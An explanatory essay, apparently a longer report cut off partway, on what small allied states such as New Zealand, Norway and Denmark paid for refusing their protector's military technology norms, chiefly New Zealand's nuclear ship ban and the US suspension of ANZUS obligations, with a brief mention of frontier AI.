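# Small states that refuse their allies' military technology, and what it costs them

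## Small states, alliances and the price of refusing a weapon

Military allies expect more of one another than help in a war. A country under another's protection may have to let foreign warships into its harbours, buy weapons that match its partner's, or stop its own firms from selling to a rival. An allied technology norm is an expectation, written or not, that partners will accept, host, use, supply or restrict a technology. Some small states have defected, a neutral term here for openly refusing such a norm while wishing to keep the relationship. Since the 1980s, governments have turned away nuclear-armed ships, banned landmines that their protector kept in its arsenal, and argued with Washington over who may buy the machines that make advanced computer chips.

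Stronger partners have responded to these refusals very differently. In 1986 the United States suspended its promise to defend New Zealand because New Zealand would not admit nuclear-armed or nuclear-powered warships to its ports. American officials could recall no other friendly country that had lost such a promise, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to End Defense of N. Zealand*. Eleven years later Norway, Canada and most other members of NATO, the American-led alliance in Europe and North America, signed a treaty banning anti-personnel landmines. The United States stayed out because it wanted to keep the weapon, but none of these allies lost American protection. On the face of it, the landmine signatories should have faced the harsher response, since they tried to outlaw a weapon everywhere, while New Zealand only restricted access to its own ports.

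The same question now applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few states and companies control those models and the chips they depend on, and many smaller countries want a say in the rules.

### Who counts as small, and what each side gets

A small state is one too weak to secure itself or set the terms of a relationship alone. Long (2022), in *A Small State's Guide to Influence in World Politics*, argues for judging size this way, relative to a particular partner. The usual alternative is a population limit. David Vital, an influential early writer on the subject, set the limit for developed countries at 10 million people, which would exclude the Netherlands and present-day Sweden, though neither can dictate terms to Washington.

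A large country often values a small partner mainly for its location, which can provide harbours, airfields and radar sites where the large country has none. *Small States, Great Power?* (Long, 2017) gives the example of Central Asian governments that played great powers off against one another after 2001 to get military and economic aid. Small partners also have useful votes, because all members have an equal vote in the United Nations General Assembly and small states are the majority in most international organisations. Their support lends legitimacy too, because an embargo backed by twenty governments looks less like one country's quarrel. A few small partners also make a component or machine that almost nobody else can make, and whoever controls such a supply, known as a chokepoint, can deny it to the many who need it.

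In return, the small state gets a promise of defence. If its ally is a nuclear power, this may be extended deterrence, a promise to defend it with nuclear weapons if necessary. The small state may also get intelligence, training, weapons, access to a large market and a chance to be heard by the stronger partner's government. Most of these benefits come from day-to-day cooperation rather than a treaty, so the stronger partner can reduce them without breaking its word.

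### Two fears and some leverage

Alliance theorists say the weaker ally fears both abandonment and entrapment. In abandonment, its partner leaves or withholds support when it matters. In entrapment, its partner drags it into a conflict where it has little or nothing at stake. Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, credits the pair of concepts to Michael Mandelbaum and uses them to describe a dilemma. Standing close to an ally lowers the risk of abandonment but raises the risk of entrapment, and keeping a distance does the reverse. Japan in the late 1950s, for example, hosted American bases and so feared being pulled into a conflict between the United States and the Soviet Union or China, yet its security treaty gave it no means of influencing what the United States did.

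*Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) argues that weak allies strongly fear both abandonment and entrapment, because they lack the means to prevent or escape either. In the standard account, weak allies fear abandonment and strong allies fear entrapment. Strong allies are in a much easier position. RAND's *Do Alliances and Partnerships Entangle the United States in Conflict?* reports that scholars have found no case of an emboldened ally entrapping the United States in a war, although concern for its own reputation and its allies' interests helped draw it into Korea, Vietnam and Libya.

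Foreign nuclear arms in a harbour may deter an attacker, but they may also make the harbour a target. David Lange, New Zealand's prime minister, made a similar argument in 1986, suggesting that his country might be safer without a security guarantee that rested on nuclear force.

Still, the two fears do not account for every refusal. Snyder deliberately leaves domestic politics out of the model and limits its Cold War argument mainly to Europe, so it fits a Pacific alliance only loosely. In a 2010 study, Amy Catalinac tested several explanations of New Zealand's decision, using interviews with 22 people involved and parliamentary debates from 1976 to 1984. The study's abstract, as quoted in the Australian policy journal Pearls and Irritations, points to a desire for autonomy. If that is right, no American reassurance about the risk of war would have settled the matter, because the New Zealanders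 wanted to decide for themselves.

Weak allies also have leverage. In a 1971 article, *The Big Influence of Small Allies*, the American political scientist Robert Keohane traced this leverage to the open and divided American government, in which a small ally that gets nowhere with one part can try another. Portugal, which hosted an American air base in the Azores, cultivated branches of the American armed forces and used their support to gain resources and achieve wider policy aims. Fifty years later, in *Influencing the United States*, James examined the relationship from the junior ally's side and sorted the tactics into bargaining, lobbying (direct, indirect or through a diaspora) and bonding, which means building close political and institutional ties.

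All of this depends on the stronger state wanting something from the alliance. Snyder separates direct dependence, the need for an ally's military help, from indirect dependence, the interest in keeping that ally from coming under an adversary's control. The United States did not need Western Europe's armies the way Western Europe needed America's, but it had a strong interest in containing Soviet power there. When a state's indirect dependence is high, its threat to abandon the ally is hard to believe.

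Location may explain why Washington punished New Zealand but not Norway. American officials in 1986 saw no direct Soviet threat to New Zealand, so the United States could drop its security promise at little risk to itself, whereas Norway borders Russia. Another possible explanation is that Washington feared other allies would copy a refusal that went unpunished. "I'd hate to see the New Zealand policy spread," said George Shultz, the American secretary of state. That fear gives a reason to punish a lone refuser, but much less reason to punish fourteen allies who have already refused together. The two explanations predict different treatment for, say, a lone refuser in a vital location, but the New Zealand and landmine cases alone are not enough to show which is right.

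### Four kinds of refusal

What a state refuses may matter as much as which state it is. The most direct form of refusal is refusing to host or use a technology. A government controls its own ports and airfields, so this kind of refusal affects its partner immediately. Shultz described ship and air access as New Zealand's principal contribution to the alliance, according to *U.S. suspends treaty tie*, a New Zealand Press Association report from August 1986. Nearly identical bans can take very different things away from an ally. Denmark and Iceland also barred nuclear weapons from their territory, but they accepted the American policy of neither confirming nor denying what a ship carries, and American ships kept calling.

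When a small state refuses to supply a weapon, material or part that its partner wants, the harm to the partner depends on how quickly it can find another source. Long's 2017 article calls the underlying resource particular-intrinsic power, the kind that oil gives a state with few soldiers. Such a resource gives a state influence only when its government threatens to withhold it or promises to grant it, and that influence seldom extends far beyond closely related matters.

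A small state can also refuse to enforce a control that a stronger partner wants on its firms' sales to a third country. These are often re-export controls, which are a supplier's rules on where a buyer may send goods or products made with them. A government that refuses lets the trade continue, but it has less say over the outcome than one that closes a port, because the stronger partner can threaten the firms directly.

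In the last kind of refusal, a government denies that anyone may lawfully have the weapon and works towards a treaty that bans it. *Small State Foreign Policy* (2017) explains that small states like to work through international organisations because these reduce the gap in power, make diplomacy cheaper and constrain large states. A ban does not directly remove anything from the stronger partner's arsenal, but it makes interoperability, the ability of allied forces to operate with shared equipment, rules and procedures, harder when one side's soldiers may not touch what the other side uses. If the treaty forbids its members to store the weapon for someone else, they must also refuse to host it.

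### Counting the cost

A cost is something the stronger partner takes away or withholds because of the refusal. Nearly everything governments have lost or feared losing falls into five kinds. Each kind of loss can also happen for reasons unrelated to the refusal, and outsiders may be unable to tell the difference.

| Kind of cost | What the stronger partner withdraws | What else could cause the same decline |
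|---|---|---|
| Security guarantee | A promise of defence, formal or understood | The shared threat fades, or the protector cuts commitments everywhere |
| Intelligence and training | Shared reports, joint exercises, places on courses | Budget cuts, or a shift of attention to another region |
| Arms and technology | Weapons sales, spare parts, licences, joint research | The small state buys less or changes supplier |
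| Trade | Market access, tariff preferences, investment | Prices fall, or new rules hit every exporter |
| Diplomatic access | Visits, invitations, early consultation | A new government cools relations for other reasons |

The hard part of applying the definition is showing that a small state bore a cost because it refused. Long raises the same problem for influence, since showing that a small state moved a great power means arguing that the great power would otherwise have acted differently. Similarly, showing that a refusal had a cost means arguing that the small state would otherwise have avoided it. Timing helps somewhat, since a decline that began years before the refusal probably has another cause. A comparison with a similar state that did not refuse is better evidence. The best evidence is a withdrawal that the stronger partner explains and sets terms for reversing.

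New Zealand's loss of its American security guarantee clearly resulted from its refusal. The United States named port and air access as the reason and suspended its obligations "pending adequate corrective measures", while Australia, which belonged to the same alliance and faced the same adversary, kept its American defence ties. Trade losses are much harder to attribute. If a refusing state's exports to its partner fall, it helps to check whether exports from a rival that gave no offence fell too.

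In June 1986 American officials said that New Zealand could go on buying spare parts for the American weapons it owned, but that they might turn down future requests for arms. This threat would harm New Zealand only if Washington carried it out. Even an actual loss may not matter to the government that suffers it. Lange told reporters that New Zealanders did not regard defence by nuclear weapons as any sort of assurance. He may have been making the best of things, but if he meant it, the United States had taken away something his government no longer valued. That was a poor way to change the government's mind, whatever effect it had on other allies.

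### Measuring influence

Whether a refusal worked is separate from what it cost, and has two parts. Home effect is whether the refusal survived elections and pressure, and whether officials applied it in practice or quietly let it lapse. Outside effect is whether other states changed their conduct because of it. Even governments that never joined a ban can be restrained by a weapon's stigma, because it threatens their reputations.

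The effect of a refusal at home is fairly easy to observe. Its effect on other states is harder to establish, because a state that follows a refuser may have been heading that way already. Long judges that a coalition of small states is unlikely to change a great power's position in the near term when its fundamental interests are at stake, though it may nudge other states and shape the agenda where interests are vague. In a 2022 book, Long suggests three questions for estimating a small state's chances with a particular great power: how far the small state's wishes are from the great power's present policy, how much the great power's policymakers care about the issue, and whether they agree among themselves. The last question is close to Keohane's point about Portugal.

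### Which cases, and which are missing

A refusal is useful for comparison when the record shows what the stronger partner wanted, how the small state openly resisted, and what followed. Nuclear ship visits qualify, as do the treaties against landmines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons. So do neutral states' dealings with Western export controls, Dutch policy on chip-making machines, and the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. These cases cover the different kinds of refusal and include some governments that later softened their position and some that suffered little for refusing. Comparing only punished states could not show what leads to punishment.

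Still, the selection omits states that received a private warning and never refused, which is a serious gap. Political scientists have long argued that power works partly through "non-decisions", the options that never reach the agenda, and a minister who drops a proposal after one telephone call from an ally leaves little trace. Omitting these cases probably makes refusal look less damaging than it is, because governments that expect heavy punishment tend to give way. Those that refuse publicly are disproportionately the ones that expected mild punishment or cared a great deal about the issue.

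Quiet refusals are also missing from the record, which has the opposite effect of making refusal look more damaging than it is. Peh and colleagues describe how junior allies use private consultations to set limits on what they will do. Norway scaled back its part in NATO's 2011 air campaign over Libya this way while staying in the coalition. An ally that gets its way privately suffers little and seldom makes the news, whereas a public quarrel in which the stronger partner wants to deter others is bound to be reported. It is not obvious which of the two distortions is larger.

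Most of the states that refused are rich democracies, and the stronger ally is nearly always the United States. Many belonged to NATO or the European Union and had other governments to turn to for support. A poor state with a single protector might suffer considerably more for refusing.

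## New Zealand bans nuclear ships, 1984 to 2026

New Zealand signed the ANZUS treaty with Australia and the United States in 1951 and relied on it for more than thirty years. Each country promised to "act to meet the common danger" if an enemy attacked one of the others in the Pacific. The alliance involved joint exercises, shared intelligence and port calls. American warships visited New Zealand about ten times a year in the 1970s, according to *The ANZUS Rift* (Short, 1999), and protesters in small boats went out to meet them.

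A Labour government had already kept nuclear-powered ships out between 1972 and 1975, mainly because nobody had settled who would pay for a reactor accident. Robert Muldoon of the National Party let them back in 1976, after the United States passed a compensation law. The earlier ban also displeased Washington, but Newlands notes in *Establishing a Rational New Zealand/United States Defense Relationship* that the reaction was much calmer than the one a decade later.

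Labour, led by David Lange, won the July 1984 election after promising to make New Zealand nuclear-free. The party meant to keep out ships that carried nuclear weapons or ran on nuclear power, while staying in ANZUS. Most voters also wanted both. Gerald Hensley, an official who travelled with Lange in these months, writes in *Friendly Fire* (2013) that about three-quarters of people polled supported ANZUS and a similar share opposed nuclear weapons in the harbours. Lange told the Americans that ship visits were an operational question and not an essential part of the treaty. Bob Hawke, the Australian prime minister, thought the alliance and the visits were inseparable, and told Lange so in Port Moresby that August.

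### The refusal of USS Buchanan

On 27 January 1985 the United States asked to send USS Buchanan, an elderly destroyer with conventional engines. The ship could carry nuclear weapons but almost certainly had none aboard. Lange was inclined to accept. His cabinet overruled him, and on 4 February he announced the refusal. (Short dates it to 1986, which cannot be right, because Shultz, the secretary of state, sent President Reagan a plan for responding on 21 February 1985.)

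Compromise was so hard because the United States, like Britain, would neither confirm nor deny that a ship carried nuclear weapons. Officially, this policy protected military secrets, but according to CSIS's *Nuclear Alliances, the NPR, and the Curious Case of New Zealand*, a ship's specifications made it fairly easy to work out what it carried. The policy was more useful to allied governments whose voters disliked nuclear weapons, because ministers could truthfully say they did not know whether ships in their harbours carried them.

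Washington could have settled the matter by telling Lange, even privately, that the Buchanan carried no nuclear weapons. But New Zealand would then have asked about the next ship, and refusing to answer would have amounted to confirming that it carried them. Voters in Denmark or Japan would also have wanted to know why their governments could not get the same assurance. Britain took the American side. In September 1984 its high commissioner had handed over a memorandum warning that an effective ban would rule out visits by the Royal Navy.

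New Zealand could have trusted visiting navies to respect its ban, as Japan, Denmark and Norway did with theirs, but Newlands explains that it did not want to make a mockery of its own policy. It could also have judged each ship by age and type, without asking the Americans anything, and the Buchanan was about as easy a case as Washington could have offered. But the cabinet wanted more than that, and Lange later wrote that "near-certainty was not now enough for us."

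### From cancelled exercises to a suspended promise

The United States responded in stages. Papers in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library show that by 21 February it had cancelled an ANZUS exercise called Sea Eagle, cancelled four smaller exercises or meetings, and reorganised two multinational exercises to leave New Zealand out. It also cancelled its army chief of staff's visit to New Zealand and a New Zealand parliamentary committee's visit to American headquarters in the Pacific.

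Reagan then approved wider guidelines under which the Defense Department was to cancel every exercise planned with New Zealand alone for 1985, remove New Zealand from ANZUS exercises, postpone official visits indefinitely and defer arms sales. Officers on exchange could finish their tours, but nobody would replace them. A more detailed draft let New Zealanders finish American courses they had started and withdrew invitations to courses that had not begun.

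Eight months later, on 21 October, the National Security Council's *U.S. Policy on the New Zealand Port Access Issue* (1985), a secret presidential directive, ended New Zealand's "special relationship" as a very close ally in government arms sales and export licences for defence equipment. In both, New Zealand would now be treated like other friendly countries. Reagan left the cuts in military and intelligence cooperation in place and kept America's security obligations under review. If New Zealand passed a port ban in a form that did further damage, officials were to recommend what else to do.

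Lange introduced a bill on 10 December 1985. The State Department had warned that New Zealand would almost certainly lose its place in the alliance if it passed a law, but Shultz acted before the vote. He suspended America's security obligations to New Zealand in a letter dated 11 August 1986. The treaty has no clause for suspending a member. According to Short, New Zealand and Australia accepted the notice because the United States would otherwise have left the ANZUS council altogether. Accepting it preserved the treaty and let Washington resume its obligations whenever it chose.

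Parliament passed the New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act in June 1987, ten months after the suspension. The law was still a bill when Washington acted against the practice of refusing ships. Newlands reverses the two events, which makes the law look like the trigger, but is probably right that the plan to legislate caused particular offence.

The Act prohibits the acquisition, testing and stationing of nuclear weapons in New Zealand. A foreign warship may enter port, or a foreign military aircraft land, only if the prime minister is satisfied that it carries no nuclear weapons. An advisory committee helps the prime minister decide, and the visiting navy does not have to declare anything. Parliament thus adopted a method close to the one the cabinet had rejected in the case of the Buchanan. The prime minister has no discretion over nuclear propulsion. The Act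 bars from internal waters any ship "whose propulsion is wholly or partly dependent on nuclear power" (quoted in Gillespie, 2026, *US ‘freeloading’ claim has put the heat on NZ’s independent foreign policy*). Nuclear-powered ships may still pass through New Zealand's territorial sea, as international law allows, but they cannot dock.

### The fear of contagion

Shultz told Reagan in February 1985 that the punitive measures were unlikely by themselves to change New Zealand's position, though he hoped they would influence public feeling there. He also wanted to discourage similar bans "in other, more critical areas". He named Australia as a government that cooperated despite anti-nuclear opposition at home. Short, drawing on a report for Congress, also lists Japan, Norway, Spain, Greece and Denmark as possible imitators.

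Japan was the most delicate case. Its parliament had resolved in 1967 that the country would not make, possess or admit nuclear weapons, yet much of the US Seventh Fleet, including aircraft carriers and submarines, was based in Japanese ports. Hensley describes a conspiracy of silence about what those ships carried, which suited every government in the region. Japanese officials had also indicated that Japan would acquire its own nuclear weapons if the American guarantee failed. Any comparison between New Zealand's policy and Japan's therefore alarmed the State Department, where, according to the senior official Paul Wolfowitz, it "caused the Japan desk in State to leave the ground". The Japanese prime minister, Yasuhiro Nakasone, wanted to stay out of the argument. The Canadian embassy in Tokyo reported that he pretended to fall asleep on a car journey with Lange in January 1985.

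Pentagon officials described the port calls as militarily unimportant but crucial as a symbol of allied unity, Aldinger reported for Reuters in December 1985 in *U.S. takes stronger line on A.N.Z.U.S*. One official said the United States needed neither New Zealand's four frigates nor its harbours for its own security, but wanted to remind allies "that a treaty is a treaty". This is hard to reconcile with Shultz's public description of ship and air access as New Zealand's main contribution to the alliance, unless Washington's message was meant mainly for the governments of Australia, Japan and Denmark.

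Concern about the same audience also limited the punishment. Shultz ruled out economic sanctions and warned Reagan against "petulance". He thought too harsh a response would let Lange cast the Americans as bullies, upset Australia, and stir up a backlash in other countries against governments that did cooperate. It would also spoil the chances of a later New Zealand government changing course.

### What New Zealand lost and kept

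The armed forces felt the loss of training most. Short flew maritime patrol aircraft alongside American exchange officers before the dispute, and on returning to the squadron in 1987 found exercises so scarce that it was hard to maintain even a reduced level of readiness. The air force suffered more than the army or navy because its American ties had been closest. Australia filled part of the gap, but it could not invite New Zealanders to exercises that included American forces, so it had the inconvenience and cost of running separate ones, as it still did in 1999. Short and Newlands were both New Zealand air force officers who wrote to argue for restoring military ties, which gave them a reason to dwell on the damage, but the loss of exercises is not in doubt.

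Accounts differ on how far the Americans cut intelligence sharing. Newlands writes that it ceased, while Short writes that the Americans severely "filtered" it but never cut it off. Short's version fits the other evidence better. The draft guidelines of February 1985 deferred a decision on whether to end agreements to exchange data. Officers from New Zealand, Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States kept meeting in long-standing groups that set common military standards. By the late 1990s New Zealanders were attending at least 75 such meetings a year, and their representatives in Washington had kept their posts throughout.

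New Zealand lost its preferential treatment in buying American arms, including spare parts, but American suppliers did not shut it out for long. It bought Seasprite helicopters with missiles from the US Defense Department and a former American navy ship in 1997. In December 1998 it provisionally accepted a ten-year lease of 28 F-16 fighters for an average of US$6.6 million a year, plus a support package of US$105 million, but a later Labour government cancelled the deal. An American law had listed New Zealand as a "major non-NATO ally" from July 1996. Short, who then worked at the embassy in Washington, recalls that its officials feared the listing was a mistake and kept quiet about it in case someone in Congress noticed.

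Diplomatic access suffered for about as long as Labour held office. The first high-level meeting after the freeze came in March 1990, when Secretary of State James Baker received New Zealand's external relations minister, Mike Moore. Stephen Solarz, who chaired the House subcommittee on Asia, had complained that American officials were "toasting the butchers of Beijing" while refusing to meet a democratic friend. In September 1991, a New Zealand prime minister had a proper meeting with an American president for the first time since 1983. Full senior contacts resumed in February 1994 after a review by the Clinton administration.

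Trade shows the least damage. According to Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, the United States bought a larger share of the country's exports in 1990 than in 1984 and supplied a larger share of its imports. American investors also bought into the state companies that Labour was selling. Some members of Congress had wanted to retaliate, and in 1985 Senator William Cohen proposed letting Washington put extra duties on subsidised New Zealand goods without first showing that they had harmed an American industry. Congress did not adopt the proposal. Cohen was secretary of defense when Short was writing, and Short suspected that this was one reason military relations had not recovered.

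These totals would not show favours that New Zealand failed to get. Wolfowitz had warned on New Zealand television that the country would lose its "influence and access" on trade, and one Pentagon official asked who in Congress would now defend it against American lamb producers. Australia signed a free trade agreement with the United States in 2004, but New Zealand, which also wanted one, did not get it. By then Australia had joined the invasion of Iraq and New Zealand had stayed out, so it is difficult to say how much of the difference was due to the ship ban.

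### France and the butter quota

The economic pressure New Zealand faced in these years came from France. On 10 July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship Rainbow Warrior in Auckland harbour, killing a photographer. The ship had been preparing to protest against French nuclear tests in the Pacific. A New Zealand court sentenced two of the agents to ten years in prison for manslaughter. France wanted them back and held up some New Zealand exports. The greater danger was that France could vote against New Zealand in the European Community, which decided how much New Zealand butter Britain could import.

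The two governments asked the United Nations secretary-general, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, to settle the matter. In July 1986 he ruled that France must apologise and pay US$7 million, and that New Zealand must transfer the agents to a French military base on a Pacific atoll for three years. He also ruled that France must not oppose the butter imports planned for 1987 and 1988. France brought both agents home before the three years were up.

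So a trade threat changed the Lange government's position within a year, on a matter New Zealanders felt strongly about. France was asking for much less than the United States was, since freeing two prisoners did not require New Zealand to abandon an election promise. Even so, the episode suggests that New Zealand was most vulnerable through its farm exports, and that the United States chose not to threaten them. Losing its defence guarantee but keeping its markets was a fairly mild outcome for New Zealand, and Shultz's memo shows that the United States intended it.

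### What the guarantee was worth

Even before the dispute, the American promise of military support was weaker than many New Zealanders believed. Australian cabinet papers from 1983, reported in the NZ Herald, show that Shultz had "quite categorically" explained its limits to the Australian and New Zealand governments. Muldoon, then prime minister, feared that voters would turn against the alliance if they learned of those limits, and tried to persuade Washington to mislead the public. The public statement after the meeting left the limits unclear.

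New Zealand also had no obvious enemy for the guarantee to deter. Its one real security worry had been instability in Southeast Asia. By the mid-1980s that had faded, and the suspension caused little public stir, according to the International Churchill Society (2015). New Zealand also kept its alliance with Australia, and any attacker would have had to deal with Australia first.

Hensley writes that Malaysia and Singapore liked having New Zealand in ANZUS because New Zealand kept a battalion in Singapore, which might draw the Americans into a war there without either country needing a treaty with Washington. New Zealand itself benefited mainly from the training, intelligence and easy access to equipment that came with membership. Losing the promise of defence mattered little as long as nobody threatened the country, but it would matter more if the Pacific became more dangerous.

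### Was it about autonomy?

Amy Catalinac tested four possible motives for the refusal, all drawn from alliance theory, and concluded that New Zealand wanted autonomy. The other three were free-riding on the protection of others, hedging against entrapment in an ally's conflicts, and soft balancing, which means using diplomacy and other non-military means to restrain a stronger state. She could not trace the refusal to any tangible interest. The reasons her interviewees gave in 2005 closely matched those that supporters of a ban had given around the time of the dispute, which makes it less likely that they were just repeating the patriotic story that later grew up around the policy. Comparing New Zealand with Australia suggested to her that allies start to want independence again when they feel less threatened. Pearls and Irritations reprints much of her conclusion.

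McGibbon (2009), in *New Zealand’s Alliance with the United States*, blames an anti-nuclear and anti-American political agenda that came out of the Vietnam War. The war clearly mattered, but the polls showing strong support for ANZUS are evidence against general hostility to America. Norman Kirk, the Labour prime minister of the early 1970s, promised to keep working with like-minded countries under "a policy of independence", which sounds more like the motive Catalinac proposes than the one McGibbon does.

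Hensley argues that Lange was a captive of Labour's left wing. At the Port Moresby breakfast, Hawke remarked that Lange did not seem convinced by his own policy, and Lange answered, "That's right." Catalinac rejects the idea that a committed minority left the prime minister and cabinet with no choice. The two accounts are partly compatible, because Hensley explains how Lange became stuck with the policy and Catalinac explains why others wanted it. But one piece of Hensley's evidence is awkward for Catalinac. Margaret Wilson, then Labour's president, recalled that party members "did not in fact think much about the foreign policy implications". Many of them seem to have opposed nuclear weapons in themselves, or feared a nuclear war, and not to have seen the American alliance as their concern.

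The government also expected to avoid serious consequences, because it thought Washington would be flexible about an ally's domestic politics. James O'Neill, who says he was involved in the decision, recalled in a reader's comment on the Pearls and Irritations page that advisers had told Lange to expect "much huffing and puffing" and little real change. If so, the cabinet did not knowingly trade the alliance for independence. Autonomy explains the cabinet's decision less well than it explains why New Zealanders kept supporting the ban once the punishment began. Catalinac found that only a bare majority supported the policy at first, and that the public rallied behind it when the United States pushed back. "The American reaction to our policy cemented it further," the deputy prime minister at the time told her.

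### Repair without repeal

The ban became secure at home in 1990. A week after Moore's meeting with Baker, the opposition National Party accepted it. Newlands considers this switch an accidental result of the thaw. National won the election that year and looked for a way to soften the law. In 1991 the first President Bush announced that American surface ships would stop carrying tactical nuclear weapons, which left nuclear propulsion as the main practical obstacle to visits. A committee set up by the new prime minister, Jim Bolger, reported in 1992 that visits by nuclear-powered ships would be safe. Nearly 75 per cent of New Zealanders still opposed changing the Act, and Bolger did not change it.

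The Americans did not soften much either. Newlands counted seven nuclear-powered aircraft carriers and seven nuclear-powered cruisers in a surface fleet of around 400 ships, so the navy could easily have sent other ships. But in 1993 Admiral Charles Larson, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, told senators that the United States should not build a relationship with a "fair weather ally". By 1999 American forces had exercised with former Warsaw Pact countries but still would not exercise with New Zealand. They were willing to go on operations with it, however. In February 1998 President Clinton telephoned Prime Minister Jenny Shipley to ask for help in the Persian Gulf, and New Zealand sent a small force.

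Two declarations repaired relations with the United States without ending the ban or the suspension. The Wellington Declaration of November 2010 set up practical cooperation in the Pacific, on matters such as disaster response and renewable energy, and implied no mutual security obligations, according to RSIS (2010), a Singapore research school. The Washington Declaration of 2012 extended the cooperation to defence. No New Zealand leader has given up the anti-nuclear position, as NZCGS's *ANZUS at 70* (2022) points out. A commentary published by Scoop, a New Zealand news site, argued that the United States had stopped challenging the nuclear policy on the unstated condition that New Zealand follow Washington and Canberra on matters they cared about more.

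In November 2016 the destroyer USS Sampson became the first American warship to visit New Zealand in more than thirty years. John Key, the prime minister, approved the visit under the 1987 Act after taking advice from officials. Bush's 1991 decision had made that judgement easy, and the United States did not have to abandon its policy of silence. New Zealand did not return to the alliance. When an Australian defence paper that year called the two countries "ANZUS allies", Key replied that New Zealand had "no intention of re-joining", as The Strategist's *Australia and New Zealand* (2016) reported.

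### New pressure in 2026

The American complaint in 2026 is about defence spending. In the middle of the year, Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, suggested that New Zealand was "freeloading" and that 2 per cent of national income was not enough. He wants partners to spend 3.5 per cent. New Zealand plans to reach 2 per cent in 2032, while Australia already spends 2.2 per cent.

The nuclear ban became an issue again because of Australia, now New Zealand's only formal ally. Australia is to acquire nuclear-powered submarines under AUKUS, a pact with Britain and the United States, and the 1987 Act would keep them out of New Zealand ports. When a reporter asked about this the day after Hegseth's remark, the defence minister, Chris Penk, said it "would be helpful" to discuss the difference between nuclear weapons and nuclear propulsion. Opposition parties objected at once, and the prime minister,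 Christopher Luxon, confirmed that the policy would not change.

New Zealand is also considering whether to join AUKUS Pillar II, the part of the pact that covers advanced military technology other than the submarines. Pillar II's first project is a system of autonomous undersea drones. Gillespie, a law professor, expects membership to be expensive and notes that, although the decision is officially still open, many of the practical steps already seem to be under way. Helen Clark, a former Labour prime minister, has argued that exploring Pillar II gives up some of the country's independence.

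Winston Peters, the foreign minister, took the other side in a speech in September. He granted that the anti-nuclear policy had raised national self-esteem, but said its effect on the country's freedom of action was more mixed, "because costs did occur". Oliver (2026) noted in *Not without costs* that Peters did not specify them. The record does show losses in military training, intelligence and access to American leaders. It is harder to say whether these losses reduced New Zealand's freedom of action, because the break with the United States also made it easier to stay out of American wars.

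The next government may not settle any of this soon. The outgoing coalition had sought closer relations with the United States, according to Chatham House's *Will New Zealand’s election change its foreign policy?* (2026), published before the vote of 7 November. The final count left it with 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority, according to News.at's *Rechte Regierung verliert Mehrheit in Neuseeland* (2026). Luxon then opened talks with the small centrist Opportunity Party. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, titled its article on the party *The power broker in New Zealand’s election has no foreign policy*, which suggests that its programme offers little basis for prediction. At the end of November, Oliver's *Kingmaker or spoiler?* (2026) considered a government unlikely before the new year.

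### Did anyone follow?

The idea of a South Pacific Nuclear Free Zone predates the port ban, although Pacific governments agreed on the treaty at Rarotonga on 6 August 1985, six months after the Buchanan affair. New Zealand's previous Labour government had raised the idea in 1975, and Australia revived it in 1983. The treaty also avoids the issue over which New Zealand broke with Washington, since each member may still admit nuclear-armed ships to its ports and nuclear weapons may still cross the zone at sea. Hensley regards Hawke's sponsorship of the treaty as a gesture to the left of his own party. If he is right, the zone helped an Australian government satisfy anti-nuclear voters without banning any ships.

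In February 1987 Washington announced that it would not sign the treaty's protocols, the parts open to nuclear powers. According to Newlands, it refused mainly because signing might strengthen calls for a similar zone in Southeast Asia. The Soviet Union signed in 1986 and China in 1987. The United States, Britain and France signed in March 1996, after the Cold War had ended and France had finished its nuclear tests.

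Neither Australia nor Japan copied the port ban, though the American punishment of New Zealand may not have been the reason. Hawke had taken his position in August 1984, before there was any punishment, and Japan depended on American protection far more than New Zealand did. Among America's allies, Denmark came closest to following New Zealand. In 1988 its parliament voted to have the government remind every visiting warship of the Danish ban on nuclear weapons. Bush's removal of nuclear weapons from surface ships in 1991 owed more to the end of the Cold War than to Lange's policy. New Zealand's later influence came through treaties, and it took a leading part in the talks that banned cluster munitions and then nuclear weapons.

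## Denmark and Palau soften their nuclear bans

Denmark declared a nuclear ban thirty years before New Zealand passed its law, and stayed in NATO. Palau, a group of Pacific islands under American administration, adopted a constitution in 1981 with a nuclear ban that only a three-quarters vote in a referendum could lift. Both wanted to keep their ties with the United States and eventually let American warships in on American terms.

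### How Denmark came to write footnotes

The Danish ban dates from 1957, when NATO was preparing to place nuclear arms with its European members. The prime minister, H. C. Hansen, declined them "under present conditions", which in practice meant peacetime, and explained that the Soviet Union might see nuclear weapons on Danish soil as a provocation. *Denmark and NATO 1949-1987* (Petersen, 1987) suggests that the allies readily accepted the ban because they saw little military need for nuclear weapons in Denmark. Denmark also continued to support a NATO strategy that relied on nuclear weapons.

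The Danish parties agreed on this policy until 1979, when NATO decided to put new medium-range missiles in western Europe unless the Soviet Union gave up its own. NATO did not plan to put any in Denmark. A Social Democratic government asked for a six-month delay, did not get it and accepted the decision. In September 1982 four centre-right parties under Poul Schlüter took office. The Social Democrats, now in opposition and under pressure from a large peace movement, turned against the missiles.

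Schlüter's coalition had 78 of the 179 seats in parliament. The Radical Liberals, a small centre party with 10 seats and an anti-militarist tradition, supported it on most domestic matters. On nuclear weapons they voted with the Social Democrats and two left-wing parties, which together had 82 seats, and this made a majority. This "alternative majority" passed resolutions on Denmark's position in NATO that the constitution obliged the government to follow. So when NATO ministers issued a joint text in favour of the missiles, the Danish minister had to add a footnote recording Denmark's reservations.

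Parliament also stopped Danish payments towards the missile sites. In 1985 it opposed the modernisation of NATO's shorter-range nuclear weapons, and in May 1986 the government had to add a footnote because parliament opposed Ronald Reagan's planned missile defence. Petersen counted about twenty resolutions by 1987. Aarhus University's *Foreign policy* gives 23 for 1982 to 1988, while Mariager, in *Den brede enigheds ophør*, attributes just under 30 security resolutions to the Social Democrats, several of them against NATO policy.

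A Danish government that lost so many votes would normally have resigned. Schlüter stayed because he wanted to carry out his economic programme, and the parties that outvoted him on missiles could not agree on a government of their own. His ministers interpreted the resolutions more or less as they liked and presented their own views to the allies.

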